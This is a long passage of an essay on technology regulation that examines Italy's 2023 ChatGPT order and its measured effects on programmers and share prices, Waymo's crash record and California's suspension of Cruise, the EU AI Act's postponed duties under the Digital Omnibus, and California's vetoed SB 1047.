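The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The size of the Antarctic ozone hole still varies with the weather from year to year. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that tracks the hole with NASA, says it would have been even larger had the chemicals been as abundant as at their peak in 2000.

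WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

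Those dates may slip because of another open-ended exemption. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape, and find that continuing emissions are now delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay it by up to a decade. Factories need no periodic permission to use these chemicals as feedstock, so no company has had to show that its leaks are as small as negotiators assumed.

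## Italy's ChatGPT order and limits on driverless taxis

In March 2023, ten days after a data leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT without exempting anyone, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol had spent years agreeing on which uses to exempt. The Italian order applied to an AI product that people were already using, as do the limits that American states and cities have placed on driverless taxis. Critics blame the order for lost output and the taxi limits for lost lives.

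### The Garante's order

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out its four grounds:

- OpenAI had not told people what it was doing with their data.
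- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but nothing checked their age.

The order was only partly precautionary. The Garante accused OpenAI of breaking an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rather than of creating an unproven future danger. But it imposed the limit before finishing its investigation, to protect people in the meantime.

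The order forbade OpenAI to process Italians' data. ChatGPT cannot run without doing so, and OpenAI therefore blocked users in Italy, although the order did not forbid Italians to use the chatbot. Programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology.

Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that young people and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor who later studied the order's effects, said that the regulator had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials", according to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023). He wanted a cost-benefit analysis and public comment first. Those steps are reasonable for a permanent rule, but requiring them would defeat the purpose of an emergency order.

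### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, listed what OpenAI had to do. The Garante would lift the order if OpenAI met the first group of conditions by 30 April.

| Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a clear notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data |
| 30 April | Base training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest", not on a contract |
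| 30 April | Let people, including non-users, correct or erase false information about them and object to the use of their data |
| 30 April | Ask users their age |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for real age verification |
| 30 September | Have the age verification system working |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. DW reported that OpenAI had published more about its data processing and given users a way to opt out. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) adds that OpenAI made the new information available across Europe, so people outside Italy benefited without losing the service.

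Unlike the Philippine court that halted Golden Rice, the Garante listed exactly what OpenAI had to do to end the restriction. But the Garante lost most of its leverage as soon as the service returned, and it later accused OpenAI of never running the information campaign. The FDA has the same difficulty when a company promises to finish trials after its drug goes on sale.

### What Italian programmers lost

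Economists could measure the order's effect on programmers because many programmers work publicly on GitHub, a website that records every change to the code it hosts. If output falls in Italy but not in similar countries over the same days, the order is a likely cause.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Its main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of software that others can download. On 3 and 4 April, the first two business days of the block, Italian programmers were about 50% less likely to publish one. The difference disappeared over the next three business days.

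The abstract overstates this as a 50% fall in output. On a typical day only 2.4% of the programmers published a release, and the drop was 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures, such as the amount of code they submitted, did not change significantly.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on 3 April and averaged 21 points above the expected level that week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, increased by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost two days setting up these tools and then carried on as before.

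A year later, the researchers replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Programmers closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks), although few people close one on any given day.

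Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They acknowledge that the chatbot may instead have distracted the beginners.

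Anyone who quotes the 50% figure should therefore quote the later result too. Both versions cover only a few days, though, and software projects take weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. It compares all 88,022 open-source developers who could be identified in Italy, France and Portugal. When the Italian developers lost ChatGPT, their productivity fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When it came back, they reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more.

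Productivity here means the number of projects started, changes saved and changes submitted, not the quality of the code. If Italians quickly got round the block, as the evidence suggests, the effect should have faded. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that workarounds and rival chatbots made little difference. If they are right, each developer lost on average the equivalent of a little over one day's work in a month of twenty working days, which is a real loss but far less than half of the country's programming.

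These results all concern the tools of spring 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, many companies had not adopted it, and programmers mostly used it to answer questions and write short pieces of code. A month without AI tools would disrupt far more work today, but the Italian studies can't show how much. The finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT is also not evidence about current models.

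### Share prices and analysts

The largest loss anyone has attributed to the order is in the stock market. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They found that the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value during the block relative to the less exposed ones, with the largest losses among smaller and newer firms.

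This 9% is a difference between two groups of companies. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole, though they caution that an event like this is a poor way to measure a whole market. Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a difference this large, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. The exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. If so, the harm came from uncertainty about what the regulator would do next, and an earlier list of conditions might have reduced it.

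The version published in a journal two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has a narrower subject. Its abstract leaves out the 9% and concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth. Comparing analysts of the same company is a good design, because bad news about the company would affect both groups.

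### The fine and the Rome court

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The decision also covered the unreported data leak, the lack of age checks and the missing information campaign. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

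On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision at OpenAI's request. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers to the regulator of the country where that office is located. OpenAI had no such office when the Garante issued its emergency order, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Garante should then have handed over the case, as other national regulators did, but it continued for another nine months.

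The judgment neither makes the 2023 order unlawful nor clears OpenAI. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe. Three years after the order, it therefore remains undecided whether it prevented unlawful use of people's data. The measured harms were small and mostly brief. Users across Europe gained better information and some new rights, but nobody has tried to value these benefits.

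### The argument that delay costs lives

The charge against limits on driverless cars is much more serious. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If driverless cars crash less often, more people die each year the cars are delayed, and a regulator who waits until they are perfect may cause more deaths than one who allows them while they still have flaws.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modeled this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies, which allowed driverless cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They estimated road deaths under each policy in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly the cars improved, how quickly people adopted them and how much people drove.

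The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. The difference sometimes reached hundreds of thousands of lives and depended heavily on how quickly the cars could improve before they went on sale. Kalra and Groves thought large improvements would be slow and difficult without experience on real roads.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, and driverless cars would take over a tenth of it. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would then save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If engineers could get from 10% to 90% in one year of private testing, waiting that year would lead to about 400 more deaths.

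Now suppose that the same improvement takes ten years on public roads but fifteen years in private testing. Under the permissive policy, the cars save an average of 2,000 lives a year for ten years and 3,600 a year for the next five:

(10 × 2,000) + (5 × 3,600) = 38,000

Under the strict policy they save nobody in those fifteen years, so waiting costs 38,000 lives.

The permissive policy has a built-in advantage in any model of this kind, because the first cars on sale are assumed to be safer than human drivers. In 2017 no one knew whether a company could make such a car, or how a regulator would recognise one. The model compares thresholds, but a regulator can't use it to check whether a particular car has passed them. Public reaction could also reverse the result. In the example, if a scandal took the cars off the road for a year after they had become 90% safer, 3,600 more people would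 die, as many as the early cars would save in nine years.

### Waymo's crash record

Measurements can now replace some of those assumptions. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

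| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. They include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's reduction was only 48%, compared with 96% at junctions.

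Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its staff have also published the method in earlier peer-reviewed papers that covered fewer miles.

The human figures come from police records and estimates of how far people drive in each area. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

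The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. A city with careful drivers and quiet streets would see a smaller reduction than the headline figure. None of the five areas has much snow. Waymo also does not adjust the comparison for the time of day.

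The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, so differences in safety equipment explain little of the gap between Waymo and the average driver.

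Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven, and a single fatal crash more or less would change the comparison by a third. For this reason, Waymo does not report deaths separately. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's simulation of its own product.

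Three serious crashes is also a small number. Waymo checks severity against police reports and marks a crash as unknown when it can't get the report. Even if three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo has therefore passed the 75% threshold that Kalra and Groves treated as a strict standard, though for injuries rather than the deaths they modeled. The case for keeping its cars off ordinary city streets until they are safer is now very weak. The data don't cover other companies' cars.

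### California and Cruise

California issues driverless taxi permits to individual companies. In October 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath.

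On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had at first shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time. A year later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

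The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement of its permits. Cruise could still test cars in California with a person at the wheel. Waymo and the other permit holders carried on as before.

California suspended only the company whose car had crashed, so San Francisco residents could still take a driverless taxi from Waymo, which had given the state no comparable reason for concern. This answers most of the charge that the suspension led to deaths. If the state had stopped every operator, it would also have stopped the cars that turned out to prevent most injuries, and Waymo might have lost years of experience on the road.

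Cruise and its owner, General Motors, bore the main loss. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the country, which California had not asked it to do. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The suspension contributed to that decision, but General Motors also cited growing competition and the expense of expanding. Cruise had concealed evidence from its regulator, so it can hardly blame the regulator for the whole loss.

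### Limits that protect jobs

Other limits apply to the whole industry, and their supporters often cite jobs as well as safety. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed studying the effects of driverless vehicles before allowing them, and requiring a human safety operator in each one. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, supported the requirement. In February 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Drivers' groups had opposed the proposal. The withdrawal left in place an old traffic law that requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel.

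Waymo and its supporters reply that these limits result in deaths. In an earlier update, when its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Its Austin figures suggest what a single city might forgo. Over 20 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo has driven there so far, its cars would have about 55 fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including three or four serious ones.

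A city where Waymo is blocked would lose that much only if every Waymo trip replaced a car trip. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and their trips add traffic. But at Waymo's average rates, each of its miles carries only 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, so its service reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. The share for a taxi service is almost certainly higher than that.

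The safety argument for requiring a human operator is therefore hard to defend for Waymo, at least in places without heavy snow. The argument about jobs does not depend on crash figures, since drivers who lose their income are harmed even if the streets become safer. But protecting them by keeping a person in every car removes most of the savings from automation, so fewer companies will run the cars and more people will be hurt in crashes.

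California's governor, Gavin Newsom, treated safety and jobs as separate questions when he vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. He said the state's vehicle regulators already had the power to make the trucks safe, and he told the state's labour agency to develop ways to reduce the effect on employment. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The Teamsters, who had supported both bills, had reason to doubt his alternative, because a plan to help displaced drivers gives them much less security than a law that requires someone in the cab.

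## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

When Italy's regulator restricted ChatGPT in 2023, it had to rely on data protection law because the European Union had no law on AI. The EU adopted one, the AI Act, in June 2024. Legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and voluntary recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly preferred. Critics say the Act is holding back Europe's AI industry. But the EU postponed many of the Act's heaviest duties in July 2026, six days before they were due to begin, so most of the rules that critics blame don't apply yet.

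### Three levels of regulation

The Act bans a few practices. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and must check compliance before sale. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, makers do this check themselves. The high-risk fields also include education and biometrics, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can also be high-risk.

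General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their developers must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### What the Act leaves free

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the current text with the changes marked, begins with broad exclusions. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the police version falls under the Act.

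The Act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions suit university laboratories, but they also leave largely unregulated what AI companies do privately with unreleased models, however capable those models are.

The Act partly exempts open-source developers, who let anyone use and modify their work. An open-source system is exempt unless it is high-risk, banned or required to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Developers of open-source general-purpose models can skip most of the technical documentation, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. They lose this exemption if their model is among the most capable. That limit is sensible because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded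 it.

A system on the high-risk list can escape the duties if it poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
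- It only prepares for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs to a standard layout would probably qualify for the exception, but one that scores applicants would not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The maker decides whether the exception applies, much as countries decide for themselves whether they still need DDT. It must, however, document its reasoning and enter the system in a public database. The Commission may loosen the four conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that harmless systems are classed as high-risk, and it must tighten them if similar evidence shows that people need more protection.

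A national authority can temporarily let a company supply a high-risk system before the formal checks are finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. Police and civil protection agencies can start using a system before they request permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

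Companies can also try out new systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a test environment supervised by a regulator for a limited time under an agreed plan. If a company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act in the sandbox, though it remains liable for any damage. Each country must have a sandbox running by August 2027, a year later than first planned. Small companies get priority in any sandbox that the EU sets up itself. The Act allows some real-world tests outside sandboxes.

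For general-purpose models, the extra duties depend on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes in just under the line:

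6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24

With 120 billion parameters, the model would be over the threshold. Its developer can argue that it is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The Commission can also move the threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. This flexibility matters because computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

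### Reviews that may come too early

Unlike the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms, the AI Act requires officials to reconsider what it regulates. Under Article 112, the European Commission must assess every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must report on the high-risk categories, the transparency rules and the supervision system, and by August 2029 on the whole Act. The Commission must repeat both reports every four years, but none of these reviews makes any rule expire automatically.

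The postponement did not move the review dates. The 2028 report would have drawn on two years of experience with listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, but will now draw on only eight months. It is due the day the duties for AI in regulated products begin. The 2029 evaluation will draw on twenty months of experience with the listed uses and a year with products, which is little time for court cases or reliable statistics.

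The reviews also focus more on gaps in protection than on costs. The 2028 report must cover whether to extend the high-risk categories or add new ones. On the economic side, the provision requires a count of the companies that have entered the market and how many of them are small, but not an account of what the duties cost or which products companies abandoned because of them. If critics rightly blamed the duties for harm, such a review could easily miss that harm.

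### The charge about competitiveness

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the charge in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report he wrote for the Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that this burden hampers innovation. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

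In June 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 150 company executives warned in an open letter that it would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models.

Nobody could have measured the effect of duties that had not begun. But a law can do harm before then if companies spend money preparing for it or cancel products they expect it to make unprofitable. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed amending the Act, drew on consultations and a panel of small businesses. Companies know their own costs best, but they gain from exaggerating them. The final amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),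 calls the compliance burden "heavier than expected" without giving a figure.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast that the AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The forecast used cost estimates from CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which objected that those costs applied only to high-risk systems, a small part of the market. The forecast was also for the first draft of the law.

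Other causes seem to matter more, judging by Draghi's own figures. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States. Close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to America. About 70% of the large AI models developed since 2017 were American. Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the Act cannot have created the gap, although it may widen it.

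The effect of data protection law is easier to measure, because the GDPR has applied since 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies had cut their stored data by 26% relative to the American ones, and the law had made data about 20% more expensive for them. This is evidence that regulation raises costs, but postponing the AI Act does not reduce the costs of the GDPR. Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU in July 2024 after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. That dispute was also about data protection, though the case is often cited as an effect of the AI Act.

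The Act binds anyone who sells in Europe, so it does not favour foreign companies there. It could still hurt European start-ups more, because they usually sell at home first and have fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of compliance.

A better test will be possible once the high-risk duties apply. Economists could compare European companies that make recruitment software, which is high-risk under the Act, with companies in the same countries that make accounting software, which mostly isn't. Both groups face the same electricity prices and shortage of capital. If investment falls only among the companies that make recruitment software, the Act is the likely reason.

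### Replies from the Act's defenders

The Commission at first rejected the companies' request. Its spokesman said in July 2025 that there would be no pause and no grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed a postponement.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider package, which also touched data protection, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That claim is hard to verify, but until the duties begin, a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects cannot rely on them, and the employer may never discover the fault. Nobody has estimated how many people this affects, so the drawbacks of both the Act and its delay are largely unmeasured.

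Some of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act also defended it. In March 2025 Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on it, joined others in warning the Commission not to use the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to narrow the law. They objected that officials would be rewriting what elected legislators had agreed.

Legislators later put several safeguards back into the amendments. The Commission had wanted to abolish public registration for systems that use the no-significant-risk exception, but the final law only shortens the form. Without registration, outsiders would have had no way to tell how often companies exempt themselves. The Commission had also wanted to drop companies' duty to train staff who work with AI. The final law keeps a weaker version, which requires companies to support such training but not to guarantee a particular level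 of knowledge.

### The missing standards

The Act states many requirements in general terms. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and technical standards are supposed to explain what that means. If a company follows a standard the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

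Without standards, a company has to guess what will satisfy the authorities and risks a fine if it guesses wrong. Some companies also lose the option of certifying their own products. Where product-safety law allows self-certification, the maker of a high-risk product can do it only if it has applied recognised standards or the Commission's own specifications, and these cover all the Act's requirements. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to certify the product, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that approve such bodies. The European Parliament and Council give late standards and late national authorities as the main reasons for postponing the duties.

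These were good reasons for some delay, but the Commission caused part of the problem. The Act allowed it to write "common specifications" itself if standards did not arrive, and required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) were still out for comment. A company could therefore have been three months from the original deadline without official guidance on whether the duties applied to it.

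### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed these dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
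| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The original bans had applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Omnibus did not suspend either.

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Legislators instead fixed the start at those latest dates. Companies now know when to be ready, and the engineers who write the standards, many of whom work for the companies affected, cannot change the starting date by finishing early or late. But if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU passes another amendment.

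The postponement will have effects long after 2027 because the duties do not apply to a system that was on sale before they start, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a recruitment program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies indefinitely without meeting the requirements. The sixteen-month delay therefore increases the number of exempt products. Many of them will probably lose their exemption within a few years, since most software changes often, but the rule also gives companies a reason not to improve an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

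The Omnibus also narrowed the Act. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery now falls mainly under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over product-safety laws delayed them. They reached a deal in early May.

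The ban on nudification apps made the Act stricter. The ban covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

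Legislators had to write this ban so that it would not outlaw every image generator. A company breaks it by selling a system made to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by deliberately making the material. Medical uses with the patient's consent remain legal, as does testing a system's safeguards. Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban was hardly precautionary, since these apps already had many victims.

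### Review process or political pressure?

The postponement came through an ordinary amendment rather than the Act's own review process. The yearly assessment in that process covers only the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and the wider reports are not due until 2028 and 2029. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took eight months to become law. Until the last weeks, companies could not be sure whether they had to comply in August 2026.

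For the nudification ban, the legislators do refer to the yearly review of banned practices. But the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, and the Parliament and the member states added it only after a scandal in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to undress real women and children in photographs. The review clause was a convenient justification, but public anger probably explains the timing.

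American politicians had also pressed the EU to relax its technology rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties, as Draghi and European companies had asked, and kept the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies. Those rules would have been an obvious target if Washington had dictated the changes.

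European industry therefore seems to have had more influence than Washington, although the duties for general-purpose models had already begun and would have been harder to suspend. The standards bodies had missed their deadline by April 2025, yet the Commission refused a pause in July. By November the standards were even later and the national authorities were behind too, but Draghi had also sided with the companies. The missing standards would have justified a delay without any lobbying, but they don't explain the narrower definition of a safety component or the weaker training duty, which address complaints about the burden of the Act itself.

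Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that waited lost nothing. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, more companies may decide to wait.

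## US bills and laws on the most powerful AI models

European companies won a delay to duties that legislators had already adopted. In California, opponents of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, helped stop it before it became law. They predicted that it would drive away start-ups and damage open-source work and research. Nobody can check those predictions, because the bill never took effect. But they influenced the milder law that California passed a year later, and other states and members of Congress have since borrowed heavily from that law.

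### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and aimed to prevent disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The final version applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training), according to The Verge Today. The original training also had to use more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

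California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to write a safety plan, guard each model against theft and keep the ability to shut it down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. From 2026, they would have needed an outside audit every year. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, chosen by the governor and the legislature, would have overseen the rules.

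### The predictions and the replies

CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at tremendous risk. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

Few start-ups or universities could spend $100 million on one model, so the bill would rarely have applied to them directly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said it might still hurt them, because small companies and academics often build on open-source models from large companies. If the law held a company responsible for what strangers did with its model, or required it to shut down copies on other people's computers, the company might stop releasing models. Researchers would then lose tools they could not afford to make.

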